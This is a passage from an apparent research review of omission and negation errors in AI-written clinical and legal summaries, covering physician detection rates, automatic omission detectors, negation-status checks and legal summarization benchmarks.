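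The share of omissions that physicians catch is hard to measure with ordinary drafts, because clinicians disagree on which missing facts count toward the total. In *CARE*, the same automatic flags missed 6.7 percent of the important omissions in clinic notes by one clinician's labels and 21.0 percent by another's. The total also depends on which possible omissions clinicians are shown. The two clinicians in *OmitEHR* agreed on about four times as many omissions when that system proposed the candidates as when a rival system did for the same summaries.

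A better experiment would plant different errors about the same fact. Researchers could start with a note that correctly records a penicillin allergy and create three flawed versions. One omits the allergy, another says that the patient has no allergies, and a third keeps the allergy but adds an invented one. Each physician would see only one version, mixed in with plenty of correct drafts, and would edit and sign the drafts as usual. The researchers would then check whether the error remains in the signed text. Because every version concerns the same allergy in the same patient, a difference in detection can't come from one fact being more important than another. The correct drafts are needed because a physician who adds and deletes things everywhere will fix some errors by accident.

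Such a study would have to be large. If physicians catch 35 percent of altered facts and 25 percent of omitted ones, researchers would need about 330 drafts with each kind of error to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If each physician reviewed two of each, as in the message experiment, the study would need about 165 physicians, compared with 20 in that experiment.

### Flipped negations

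There appears to be no published experiment in which researchers planted a flipped negation in a clinical summary and counted how many physicians corrected it. The closest evidence comes from radiology.

In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025), language models searched real reports for several kinds of error, including negations that reversed the intended meaning. Two radiologists reviewed 50 suspected negation errors. Both confirmed 12, and at least one confirmed 31, so they disagreed on 19. They disagreed on only six of 50 suspected transcription errors and eight of 50 suspected left-right mix-ups.

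This experiment tested the models rather than the radiologists' alertness, because the models had already flagged the sentence. But it suggests that a reader who stops at the right sentence may still be unsure whether the "no" belongs there. Unlike a misspelled word, a wrong or missing "no" doesn't look like an error, because "effusion" and "no effusion" are both plausible findings.

Swapping left and right is a similar error, since it changes one word and leaves a fluent sentence. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* describes a test with 64 errors in 100 reports. One resident caught 39 percent of the side swaps and another caught 28 percent. The language model DeepSeek-R1 caught 94 percent from the text alone, so the reports contained enough information to detect nearly all the swaps, including most of those the residents overlooked.

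If physicians catch flipped negations about as often as side swaps or wrong expansions, they correct 27 to 39 percent of them. The 12 negation errors per 100 notes in the Tortus audit would fall to between seven and nine per 100 signed notes. This is a rough extrapolation from other types of error, other kinds of text and an old model, but it is hard to find a better one.

### Time, access to the source, memory and trust

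Reviewers catch far more errors in some studies than in others. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which Gertz and colleagues added omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right swaps to a set of 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3 percent of the errors, and attending radiologists and residents caught 80.0 percent.

| Study | Reader's task | Errors | Share caught |
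|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Edit and send a reply | Four errors in patient messages | About 33% |
| Yesil | Edit and sign a discharge document | Unsupported additions | 82% |
| Yesil | Edit and sign a discharge document | Wrong expansions | 27% |
| *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* | Find errors in a report | Side swaps | 28% and 39% |
| *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* | Find errors in a report | Mixed, including spelling | 80% to 89% |

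The type of error explains some of this range, and whether finding errors was the reader's only task probably explains some more. Review time may also matter, but none of these studies gave some physicians more time than others, so they can't isolate its effect. The Korean physicians took a median of 32 seconds to finish an AI-drafted note. In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each scribe draft. The fastest human reader in the test by Gertz and colleagues needed only 25.1 seconds per report. Half a minute may be enough for a short text when the reader is looking for mistakes, but far too little for a long note when the reader mainly wants to finish it.

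Reviewers need the source to catch many errors, but having it is not enough. The physicians in the message experiment had the patient's message in front of them and still missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. The source can also be wrong. O'Kane and colleagues report that speech recognition often mishears or drops short answers such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which can mean yes and no. If the software transcribes a "no" as a "yes", a reviewer who compares the note with the transcript will find that they agree. Finding the mistake requires the recording or someone who remembers the conversation.

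A doctor who has seen the patient should find it easier to notice what an AI draft omits. In the Stanford pilot of AI-drafted discharge summaries, many of the missing items concerned events after the software wrote its overnight draft, or laboratory and pathology results stored outside the notes, according to epocrates. A doctor who looked after the patient that morning may know about these, but an outside reviewer with only the notes would not. TechTarget quotes a statement from the study that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review". However, the physicians could report only the omissions they noticed, so the study doesn't show how many they missed.

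The most encouraging figure for human review comes from speech recognition, an older technology. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which review cut clinically significant errors in dictated notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Clinicians who have dictated a note know what it should say, and a misheard word often turns the sentence into nonsense. Language models rarely write nonsense, so the same clinicians may miss more errors in their drafts.

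Physicians may also miss more errors when they trust the drafts. Fourteen of the 18 drafts in the message experiment had no planted error, and Biro and colleagues suggest that this may have caused a "vigilance decrement", meaning that the physicians paid less attention because the drafts were usually fine. The experiment did not test this explanation, because all the physicians saw the same mix of drafts. A test would need to give some physicians many faulty drafts and others very few.

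Readers are good at finding errors when they are looking for them and errors are common. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists checked reports without knowing how many errors the researchers had planted. They logged an average of 1.3 errors in reports with one or two planted errors, 2.7 in reports with three or four, and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. In 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, they logged only three in total. By contrast, a doctor signing notes at the end of a clinic has few errors to find and another task to finish.

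If doctors become less vigilant as drafts improve, better models will reduce errors in signed notes by less than they reduce errors in drafts. Suppose 20 percent of drafts contain a serious error and doctors catch 60 percent of these, which leaves eight faulty notes per 100. If a new model halves the share of faulty drafts to 10 percent, but doctors relax and catch only 30 percent of them, seven signed notes per 100 will still be faulty.

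## Tests of methods that prevent or find these errors

Doctors who sign AI drafts overlook many of the errors in them. Better prompts could reduce these errors, and automatic checks could show doctors where errors are likely. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly on omissions.

### Better prompts

Asgari and colleagues used their 18 configurations to look for a better way of writing notes. In one prompt, they told GPT-4 that every decision was "life or death" and asked for all relevant information under a list of headings. GPT-4 made 24 major omissions in 25 notes. In a later prompt, they dropped the warning and told GPT-4 to include all important negations and all positive findings, always record whether the patient had drug allergies, and preserve quantities. Major omissions fell to 10, minor omissions from 114 to 74, and major hallucinations from four to one.

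The fall in major omissions is probably real. If both prompts were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 10 would happen only about 2 percent of the time. The true figure is somewhat higher because one confusing consultation can cause several omissions. The fall in major hallucinations could easily be due to chance.

Several instructions changed at once, so it is harder to tell which one helped. The later prompt also had a different template and told GPT-4 to write "unknown" when the transcript didn't give a problem's status. Requiring negations should help with lost pertinent negatives, but it might also encourage sweeping ones such as "No other significant symptoms." The comparison of the two prompts doesn't separate negation errors from other hallucinations, so it can't show whether that happened. The researchers revised their prompts after seeing errors on the same 25 consultations,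 so the gains may be smaller on new ones.

The study's largest improvement came from prompts that made GPT-4 fill in a fixed data structure. Over four versions of these prompts, major omissions fell from 61 to 0 and minor ones from 130 to 54. The first version was unusually bad, so much of this gain came from fixing it. The revisions also added nearly the same content rules, which is some evidence that the rules help as a group.

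The notes got much worse when GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. Major omissions rose from 24 with the "life or death" prompt to 47, and major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25. This is probably because facts missing from the list can't appear in the note, while facts on the list have lost the context that showed what they meant. The test used one extraction prompt and a 2023 model, so the method might still work with newer models.

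*uMedSum* (Nagar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repairs a summary after a model has written it. The software splits the summary into small statements and deletes those that an entailment model classifies as unsupported. It then inserts key sentences from the source that resemble nothing in the summary. The order matters because deleting a statement can create an omission. If the first step deleted "has stopped methotrexate", the second could restore what the patient actually said, but only if the software had ranked that sentence as key, which depends on similarity between texts rather than clinical importance.

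In difficult cases, where summaries had unsupported or missing information, doctors preferred the repaired versions six times as often as summaries from an earlier GPT-4 method. That suggests the repairs helped, but it doesn't show how many errors remained.

### A list of facts to look for

Ordinary language-model judges rarely detect omissions. Checking whether a note records the penicillin allergy is easier than checking whether anything is missing, but someone first has to know to look for the allergy. Omission detectors therefore list the facts in the source, check whether the summary contains each one, and assess which missing facts matter.

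*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) scores omitted facts by their importance to diagnosis. GPT-4 lists the facts in a doctor-patient conversation, marks those missing from the summary, and lists up to ten possible diagnoses. A missing fact scores 1 if it is critical to the diagnosis, 0.5 if it is important and 0.1 otherwise.

Each fact also gets a uniqueness score of 1/n, where n is the number of facts that point to the same underlying mechanism for or against a diagnosis. If fever, chills and headache all point to inflammation, each scores 1/3, because a doctor could still suspect inflammation without one of them. A fact that is the only evidence of its kind scores 1. The method takes the highest score for each missing fact and adds them up:

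Omission score = Σ max(importance, uniqueness)

The paper's example is a 49-year-old woman with heart failure who complains of tiredness and dizziness. Her summary leaves out a low hemoglobin level (scored 1), slightly reduced heart function (0.5), and a trip to Vermont and two cheeseburgers (0.1 each). The fact that she has had no shortness of breath or trouble lying flat at night also scores only 0.1. That seems too low, because both symptoms can be signs of worsening heart failure, so their absence is a pertinent negative.

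Scoring facts by their effect on the diagnosis also undervalues those that matter only for treatment. In the invented visit, methotrexate would score highly because it could explain the cough. The penicillin allergy would probably score 0.1 because it is irrelevant to the cause of the cough.

Three doctors checked GPT-4's assessments of 330 facts. They agreed with 80 percent of its decisions about whether a fact was missing and with 89.3 percent of its grades for importance. The second figure is surprisingly high, given how much graders disagree about importance in other studies. The doctors apparently saw GPT-4's grades and changed only those they thought were wrong, which tends to raise agreement.

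### Two working detectors

Fox and colleagues tested two detectors on their benchmark of notes with one planted error. The first is a pipeline of separate model calls. One call is given the transcript without the note and lists the important facts, about 39 per consultation. A second drops unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest for severity. Further calls check whether the note contains each fact and recheck any that seem to be missing. The pipeline flags the note if at least one critical fact is absent.

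Much of the method's performance comes from that final rule. One missing fact out of 38 lowers a note's coverage by only 2.6 percentage points, and even intact notes averaged 95.3 percent coverage, compared with 92.9 percent for notes with an omission. On held-out notes, a cut-off on average coverage caught 7.6 percent of omissions, while the final rule caught 20.6 percent from the same verdicts, with the same false-alarm rate.

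The second detector makes a single model call, using the list-and-check prompt from the team's first GEPA search but this time letting the model reason. It scores the note out of 10, and any score below 10 counts as a flag. The published result is the majority verdict of three runs.

The pipeline detected 24.6 percent of the notes with an omission and raised false alarms on 2.7 percent of intact notes. The single call detected 36.9 percent and raised false alarms on 6.2 percent. For critical omissions, the detection rate was 39.7 percent for the pipeline and 58.9 percent for the single call.

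The list accounts for only part of the improvement. When the team gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score, paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.786. A longer list can also cause false alarms. Another method checked about 62 unfiltered facts per consultation and flagged 98.7 percent of intact notes, because a sensible note doesn't contain them all.

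One objection is that the pipeline resembles the procedure that built the benchmark and uses the same model to list the facts. The 62-fact method's results weaken this objection somewhat, because its coverage score separated flawed notes from intact ones about as well as the simpler pipeline did (0.801), even though it used different prompts and a different model for the list.

### What the flags would mean in 1,000 notes

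Suppose 300 of 1,000 notes have an omission and the detectors perform as they did on the benchmark.

| | Pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission, flagged | 74 | 111 |
| Notes with an omission, missed | 226 | 189 |
| False alarms | 19 | 43 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 72% |

A flag from either detector would usually be right, but the lack of a flag would be only weak evidence that a note had no omission. The pipeline would leave 907 notes unflagged, and 25 percent of those would still have an omission. The rate would be 22 percent among notes the single call left unflagged, compared with 30 percent among all notes. A clinic that let doctors skim the unflagged notes would leave most omissions in place.

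The single call costs about 5 cents per note, and the pipeline costs 45 cents. The pipeline identifies the missing fact, so a doctor can check it in seconds. The single call gives only a low score, so the doctor has to reread the note against the transcript.

Both detectors raised many more false alarms on notes by commercial scribes. Fox and colleagues ran them on the 261 census notes they had used to test the ordinary judge. The pipeline flagged 51.7 percent of the 87 notes with a verified omission and 22.4 percent of the 174 others. The single call flagged 85.1 percent of the first group and 44.2 percent of the second. At those rates, the pipeline would raise about 157 false alarms on the 1,000 notes, and the single call about 309. Some of these alarms may point to real omissions that did not meet the census's strict standard.

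With a new cut-off, the single call flagged 28 of the 87 notes and 9 of the 174, compared with 26 and 17 for the best ordinary judge. This advantage is modest and may shrink on other notes, because the team chose the new cut-off using these same notes. The pipeline flagged 45 notes with a verified omission. In 34 of them, it named the fact identified as missing in the census, according to an automatic comparison of the wording.

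### When the fact is still in the note

Both detectors fail when the note repeats the deleted fact somewhere else. The pipeline caught none of the 57 omissions of this kind. The single call caught four, or 7 percent, which is about its false-alarm rate.

Suppose a scribe leaves a tender abdomen out of the examination section but writes in the assessment that the tenderness suggests gallstones. The detector checks whether the note contains the tenderness and correctly finds that it does. Better reasoning wouldn't help, because the detector would have to check whether the examination section records the finding. Fox and colleagues propose checking coverage section by section but haven't tested it. Such a check would need rules about where each fact belongs, and it would flag some notes that many doctors consider complete.

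Leaving out these 57 disputed cases raises the detection rate to 31 percent for the pipeline and 44 percent for the single call, so repetition explains fewer than half of the misses.

### Learning from past summaries

The detector in *OmitEHR*, a paper from November 2026, learns which facts matter from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use. It defines the possible omissions as the overlap between two sets of source sentences:

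Possible omissions = {K sentences with the highest f_sal} ∩ {sentences with f_cov = 0}

f_sal is the predicted probability that a clinician would include the sentence's content in the summary, given the rest of the record. The coverage label f_cov is 2 if the AI summary states the content directly, 1 if it reflects it indirectly and 0 if it omits it. The researchers set K to 100, so a language model checks at most 100 sentences, however long the record is. A check took under 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents.

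To train the salience model, the researchers used notes from 5,000 admissions to one hospital's internal medicine service. GPT-5-mini compared each of the 2.9 million sentences in the notes with the hospital course that a clinician had written. It labeled 5.9 percent of the sentences as stated directly in the course and another 30.5 percent as reflected indirectly. The researchers then trained a smaller model to predict these labels. The labels are imperfect. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5-mini's agreement with two clinicians was 0.45 and 0.41, while the clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.65.

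In the blinded review of its 250 candidates for 25 AI-written summaries, at least one clinician confirmed 141 and both confirmed 71. When GPT-5-mini judged importance instead of the trained model, at least one clinician confirmed 83 and both confirmed 17. This is good evidence that past summaries are a better guide to importance than a prompted model of that size.

The review is weaker evidence that any particular candidate was a serious omission. Each candidate came with a short AI-written explanation of its place in the patient's history, which may have made it seem more important. The researchers also didn't mix in sentences that the summary already covered, so they can't tell how readily the clinicians would have confirmed a bad candidate.

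The review also doesn't show how many omissions the detector missed. It never checks a sentence outside the top 100, and on average the top 100 contained only about half of the sentences labeled as salient.

Because the model learns from past summaries, the method can correct occasional omissions by individual doctors but preserves omissions that most doctors share. If doctors mention a certain type of fact in 80 percent of the summaries where it belongs, the model should learn a probability of about 0.8, rank the fact highly, and catch it when an AI summary leaves it out. If they mention it only 10 percent of the time, the model learns a probability of 0.1 and the fact probably never reaches the top 100.

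This problem may affect pertinent negatives most. The labeling guide gives "All other systems reviewed and are negative" as an example of a sentence that a hospital course doesn't reflect. Dropping that sentence is usually sensible, but a model trained on thousands of examples of doctors dropping negatives may learn to rank the important ones low too. Clinicians who review the model's candidates may have the same habits and may not notice what is missing. A hospital could reduce the problem by adding a fixed list of facts to check in every record, such as allergies and pending tests, regardless of their predicted salience.

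### A limit on missed omissions

The system in *CARE* also combines importance with coverage, but a language model judges both, and the user sets a limit on the share of omissions it may miss. GPT-5-mini rates each source sentence five times for importance and for absence from the summary. The system shows the sentence to the reviewer if both average ratings reach their thresholds:

importance ≥ τ and non-coverage ≥ γ

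To choose the thresholds, the researchers had GPT-5 label the omissions in a set of calibration documents. The method then accepts only pairs of thresholds that pass a statistical test. With the paper's settings, there is at least a 95 percent chance that the chosen thresholds miss, on average, no more than 15 percent of a document's omissions. This guarantee requires at least 19 calibration documents, because if the true miss rate were just over 15 percent, the probability of missing nothing in n documents could still be as high as 0.85ⁿ, which first falls below 5 percent at n = 19.

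The researchers had to choose both thresholds together. When they set the importance threshold first and then added a coverage threshold without testing the combination, the miss rate rose to between 19 and 50 percent.

The system found 89 to 92 percent of the labeled omissions in five collections of documents. To do so, it had to show reviewers 26 percent of the source sentences for chest X-ray reports, 29 percent for clinic conversations and 62 to 72 percent for the three collections of longer documents. For an average hospital course, reviewers would have to read 71 of 115 source sentences, which saves little time over reading them all.

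Much of this burden comes from how omissions were labeled. Nearly half of the source sentences for hospital courses are labeled as omissions, or about 56 per summary, which is too many to fit in a summary about one seventh the length of its source. About 50 of the 71 sentences shown would be correctly flagged under these labels, so a more accurate judge couldn't shorten the list much, but a stricter definition of importance could.

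The guarantee also holds only on average and only for documents like those in the calibration set. It depends on GPT-5's labels, and it allows the system to miss individual omissions. The system failed to show at least one omission in 56 to 94 percent of the long documents.

Three clinicians tested the system in 75 reviews. They highlighted 50.4 percent of the omissions without it and 60.3 percent with it, an increase that could be due to chance. Counting omissions that the system showed, even if the clinician ignored them, raises the second figure to 79.0 percent. Reviews with the system took about 11 minutes each, no longer than those without it. An automatic check of the edited summaries found similar reductions in omissions with and without the system, so the study doesn't show that the system led to better summaries.

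### Checking the status of each finding

A summary with a flipped negation still names the finding, so a check has to compare the finding's status in the summary with its status in the source. Software can do this by labeling each finding in both texts as present, absent or uncertain, matching the findings, and comparing their labels.

| Status in source | Status in summary | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
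| Absent | Present | Flipped negation |
| Present | Absent | Flipped negation |
| Uncertain | Present | Uncertainty hardened into fact |
| Not mentioned | Absent | Unsupported negative |
| Present or absent | Not mentioned | Omission, if the finding matters |

*A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues, 2001) introduced NegEx, a program that uses lists of phrases to label negated findings. According to *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text*, one list holds phrases that negate what follows, such as "no signs of", another holds phrases that negate what comes before, such as "unlikely", and a third holds phrases that look like negations but aren't. *Negation's Not Solved* reports that the original test used 1,000 sentences from discharge summaries.

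Current tools are accurate on single texts. *ClinicalBench* (2026) extends NegEx's approach to seven kinds of status and reaches an F1 score of 0.970 for absent findings in a sample of hospital records, but only 0.875 for present findings. Its most common mistake is to mark a finding as possible because a word such as "likely" is nearby. This would matter when comparing a summary with its source. If a finding were wrongly marked as possible in the source but correctly marked as present in the summary, the summary could appear to have turned an uncertain finding into a definite one.

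Models trained to detect negation usually do better than general ones. In *Beyond Negation Detection*, Kocaman and Gul (2025) report an accuracy of 0.962 for their fine-tuned model and 0.901 for GPT-4o, although they were testing models from their own software library. The gap has since narrowed, at least for radiology. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (Weng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores of 0.982 to 0.985 for small models trained on 4,200 labeled reports, and 0.974 for GPT-5.3 Chat with ten examples in its prompt. These results may not carry over to other languages. *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection*, which covers German emergency medicine, reports that two general models were unreliable on negation and that a fine-tuned one did much better.

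None of these studies compares a source with its summary, which is harder than the scores suggest. If a tool labels 97 percent of findings correctly in each text, and its mistakes in the two texts are independent, both labels will be correct for about 94 percent of findings. In a summary with 30 findings, the tool would report nearly two false mismatches. If real flips are as common as negation errors in the Tortus audit (0.12 per note), the tool would report about 15 false mismatches for every real one. The ratio should be lower in practice, because a tool that misreads a phrase in the source will often misread the same phrase in the summary. Even so, a status check would work best as a first filter, with a stronger model reviewing each mismatch before a doctor sees it.

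The check would also miss some reversals. "No other significant symptoms" doesn't name a finding to match. NegEx processes one sentence at a time, so it can't combine a doctor's question with the patient's answer. A long record can correctly list a fever as present on Monday and absent on Thursday, so the software has to identify which entry the summary describes. "Has not stopped methotrexate" is about a patient's use of a drug, so a tool that detects only symptoms and diseases would miss it.

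Fox and colleagues' pipeline might catch some of these reversals as apparent omissions. If its list includes "patient is still taking methotrexate" and the note says the opposite, it should mark that fact as absent. The study doesn't report results for reversals separately, so it can't show how often this works.

### What a test set needs

A hospital comparing these methods needs a test with planted errors of both kinds. A person or an independent model must confirm that each error is real, by checking that a deleted fact is gone from the whole note or that an added or removed "not" makes the statement false. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove a fact completely, nearly half of their attempts failed such checks.

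Each flawed note also needs an intact twin to measure false alarms, and some twins should have harmless changes in wording.

Severity grades are also necessary, but one grader isn't enough. A physician author blindly graded ten facts that had triggered the pipeline's rule and agreed with the critical grade for only one. After a second look with more context, the physician agreed on six. The physician considered all ten clinically material, so the disagreement was about degree, but the pipeline's rule depends on whether a fact is critical.

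Tests should score reversals and omissions separately. On the benchmark, the pipeline's paired discrimination was 0.795 for omissions and 0.661 for added or altered content, while the best ordinary judge scored 0.634 and 0.939. The ordinary judge has the higher simple average, 0.787 to 0.728, although on single notes it detected only a third as many omissions as the pipeline. Tests should also score reversals separately from other alterations, such as wrong doses, and include about 100 examples each of dropped negations, added negations and sweeping negatives. With 100 examples, a detection rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

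The set should also include naturally occurring errors, from consultations that nobody used to tune the detector. Planted errors show exactly what a detector can find, but false alarms jumped on scribe notes, which shows that a cut-off chosen on clean test notes can fail on notes that are incomplete in several places.

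## Evidence from legal summarization

Lawyers use AI summaries of judgments, contracts and witness testimony, where a reversed or missing fact can decide who wins. Dropping a "not" can change "not liable" to "liable", or turn a ban on disclosing a document into a duty to disclose it. A summary can also name the wrong winner without dropping a "not", for example by saying an appeal was dismissed when it was allowed.

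Take an invented case. A leaking pipe ruins a tenant's carpet. She had emailed her landlord about the leak, but he did nothing. She sues, loses and appeals. The appeal court writes:

> A landlord is not liable for damage from a hidden leak unless the tenant has reported the leak in writing. The landlord argues that an email is not a report in writing. We disagree. The appeal is allowed.

Suppose a summary gives the rule as "A landlord is not liable for damage from a hidden leak." Every word comes from the judgment, in its original order, but the rule as stated is false. A lawyer who relied on it might tell another tenant with a similar email not to sue. In the invented doctor's visit, omitting the penicillin allergy left a gap but made no other sentence false. Omitting an exception or condition from a rule also makes the remaining statement false, much like the sweeping negatives in the Tortus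 audit.

Another summary might say "An email is not a report in writing." The judgment contains those words too, but as the losing side's argument. Judges often set out an argument at length before rejecting it, and the words "the landlord argues" may come a paragraph earlier. A check that compares single sentences could therefore mark the summary's sentence as fully supported even though it states the opposite of the ruling. A summary can make a similar error by presenting a dissenting judge's view as the court's. If it leaves the dissent out, it can still report the outcome correctly, but a lawyer who hopes to challenge the decision would need the dissent.

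### Supreme Court opinions

*CaseSumm* (Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative expert evaluation, in which paid law students compared summaries of US Supreme Court opinions. After reading an opinion, the students ranked five summaries of it without knowing their sources and counted the false statements in each. The five were the Court's official summary, called a syllabus, summaries from the legal information services Westlaw and Oyez, one by GPT-4 Turbo, and one by a small Mistral model fine-tuned on the Court's syllabuses. The students completed 57 readings of 33 opinions.

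Mistral had higher automatic scores, but the students most often preferred GPT-4. With the syllabus as the reference, Mistral scored 48.1 out of 100 on ROUGE-1 and GPT-4 scored 45.1. Length probably explains much of this gap. Syllabuses averaged 750 words, Mistral's summaries 447, and GPT-4's 321. Even a perfect 321-word summary could contain only about 43 percent of the words in a 750-word syllabus.

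The students found ten factual errors in Mistral's summaries, and roughly 20 percent of the summaries had at least one. GPT-4's summaries were about as accurate as the syllabuses and Oyez. Heddaya and colleagues checked the flagged summaries against the opinions and published six examples, two of which reverse a fact. In the first, a death penalty case, Mistral wrote that the District Court had ruled for the prisoner and found the Texas scheme unconstitutional, when that court had rejected all his arguments. A reader who knew only that the Supreme Court affirmed the decision would conclude that the prisoner had won. In the second, Mistral described a law school applicant as Black, although the opinion makes clear he was not a minority applicant.

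GPT-4's errors were subtler. Summarizing a case about the US flag, it wrote that the Court had rejected the state's interest in preserving the flag as a symbol. The Court had actually assumed, for the sake of argument, that this interest was valid, and ruled against the state anyway. The summary names the right winner, but a lawyer who relied on it could cite the case for something the Court never decided.

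ROUGE scores correlated moderately (0.54 to 0.57) with the students' rankings of how much relevant information each summary contained. This may be partly because both ranked Westlaw's 142-word summaries near the bottom. G-Eval, which uses a language model as a judge, did no better overall. None of these comparisons used the students' error counts, so they don't show whether any automatic score changes when a summary reverses a fact. The rankings also show only which summary left out the least, not how much each one left out.

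### Copied sentences and cautious prompts

People and metrics disagreed even more sharply in an older study. In *Applicability of Large Language Models and Generative Models for Legal Case Judgement*, Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh (2024) asked three senior law students to score summaries of 25 Indian and 25 British Supreme Court judgments from 1 to 5. The students didn't know which system had written each summary. The table gives the results for the Indian judgments, with automatic scores from a larger set of 100. SummaC is an entailment metric.

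| System | ROUGE-2 | SummaC | Students: factual accuracy | Students: relevant information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, long sections | 0.149 | 0.633 | 4.20 | 2.98 |
| LegLED, fine-tuned on Indian judgments | 0.255 | 0.855 | 3.85 | 3.61 |
| CaseSummarizer | 0.238 | 1.000 | 3.64 | 3.54 |
| Davinci | 0.195 | 0.635 | 3.49 | 3.46 |
| ChatGPT, short sections | 0.186 | 0.573 | 3.46 | 3.34 |

The students gave the highest mark for accuracy to the system with the lowest ROUGE-2 score. They also thought its summaries contained the smallest amount of relevant information, so it may also have omitted the most.

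CaseSummarizer copies sentences from the judgment, which explains its perfect SummaC score. Yet the students gave it only 3.64 for accuracy on the Indian judgments and 3.62 on the British ones, the lowest of the five systems there. Deroy and colleagues don't explain these marks. The copied sentences may have lost their context, as the landlord's argument did in the invented case. The students agreed only moderately on accuracy (a kappa of 0.42), so small differences between systems mean little.

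The researchers mostly describe wrong sums of money, invented statutes, misnamed judges and American courts in Indian cases. They also describe an omission, in which ChatGPT dropped the name of an Act and left "the provisions of, (44 of 1954)". None of their examples reverses a ruling, but their search could easily have missed a change from "not liable" to "liable", which introduces no new name or number. They concentrated on sentences with low SummaC scores and on names and numbers that didn't appear in the judgment.

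When told to avoid hallucinations and inconsistencies, ChatGPT's SummaC score on the Indian judgments rose from 0.573 to 0.600, but its ROUGE-2 score fell from 0.186 to 0.128. The summaries named an average of 13.9 people, organizations and other entities, down from 16.5. The instruction seems to have made the summaries slightly more faithful but less complete.

### Press releases from German and European courts

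Germany's highest courts publish press releases that explain their decisions to the public. In *CourtPressGER*, Nagl, Elganayni and colleagues (2025) had language models write such releases. Three annotators, one of them an attorney, ranked the generated and official releases for 14 cases without knowing which were official. They consistently ranked the official ones highest, and GPT-4o's came closest.

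The automatic metrics ranked the systems very differently from the annotators. A small fine-tuned model that the annotators ranked second to last got the highest BERTScore. FactCC, which is meant to measure factual consistency, scored all the systems between 0.49 and 0.52 and put the annotators' lowest-ranked system slightly ahead of GPT-4o. Nagl and colleagues point out that FactCC was designed for English, so its scores may be of little use for German texts.

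Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as a judge, agreed much more closely with the annotators, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across ten systems. But these systems ranged from GPT-4o to small models that wrote poor German releases, and a judge can rank systems that differ this much without detecting a missing "not" in any one text. *BriefMe* (2025) gives similar evidence from summaries of arguments in legal briefs. An author with legal training found that a model judge separated good summaries from poor ones, but that some summaries rated 4 and 5 were nearly identical.

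Newer models may make fewer errors. In *CJEUSumm*, Rataj, Steffes and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and smaller versions of both on decisions of the European Union's top court in English, German and Polish. They found no substantial problems with faithfulness, but they call their manual inspection "anecdotal". This finding is a reason to doubt that the error rates of 2023 models still apply, but it doesn't provide a new rate.

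Even a careful expert evaluation can leave reversals unrecorded. In *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026), law experts were told to look for contradictions in summaries of Indian judgments, but they had to give reasons only for scores of 3 or less. An expert who noticed a reversed finding and still gave the summary a 4 would not have to record it.

### A regulator's trial and a product benchmark

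In early 2024, Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, hired Amazon Web Services to test AI summaries of public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. The submissions were policy documents rather than judgments, but the reviewers had to find relevant facts in similarly long texts. According to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, the AI summaries scored 47 percent, and human summaries did better on every criterion. The human lead was particularly large in finding references to ASIC, where a missed reference is an omission.

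The five reviewers complained that the AI summaries left out relevant information, included incorrect information, and lost emphasis and nuance. They thought the summaries might create extra work because someone would have to check them against the submissions. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* quotes Amazon's caution that other models might perform differently, and the trial was nearly three years old by the end of 2026.

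A year later, AI products beat lawyers at summarizing documents in a benchmark by the evaluation company Vals AI. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel came first. Other products, including vLex's Vincent AI and Vecflow's Oliver, also beat the lawyers. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) describes how software scored each response by comparing it with a reference answer, with no information about who or what had written the response. The result therefore depends on how well the software detects missing and reversed facts.

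### When a harmless "not" lowers the score

Some metrics also penalize harmless negations, as Ramprasad and Wallace found with shorter texts. A legal example would be changing "the appeal failed" to "the appeal did not succeed".

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* tests six metrics on 351 human-written summaries of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights. GPT-4o reworded each summary in several ways, with instructions to keep the meaning. For one version, the instructions were to add logically equivalent negations. The metrics then scored the summaries against the judgments.

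| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | With negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

MiniCheck and UniEval scores hardly changed with paraphrasing but fell by about half when GPT-4o added negations. AlignScore scores fell equally in both cases, and SummaC-Conv scores fell slightly more with paraphrasing. A low score from AlignScore or SummaC-Conv could therefore reflect only rewording.

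The researchers conclude that the metrics handle logical negation poorly. But GPT-4o didn't always keep the meaning when it reworded summaries using negation. In their example from a scientific summary, software that learns from observations became software that does "not learn from observations", and an "unsolved" problem became "solved". Their automatic check flagged 56 percent of the sentences in the negated legal summaries as contradicting the original, compared with at most 3 percent for any other kind of rewording.

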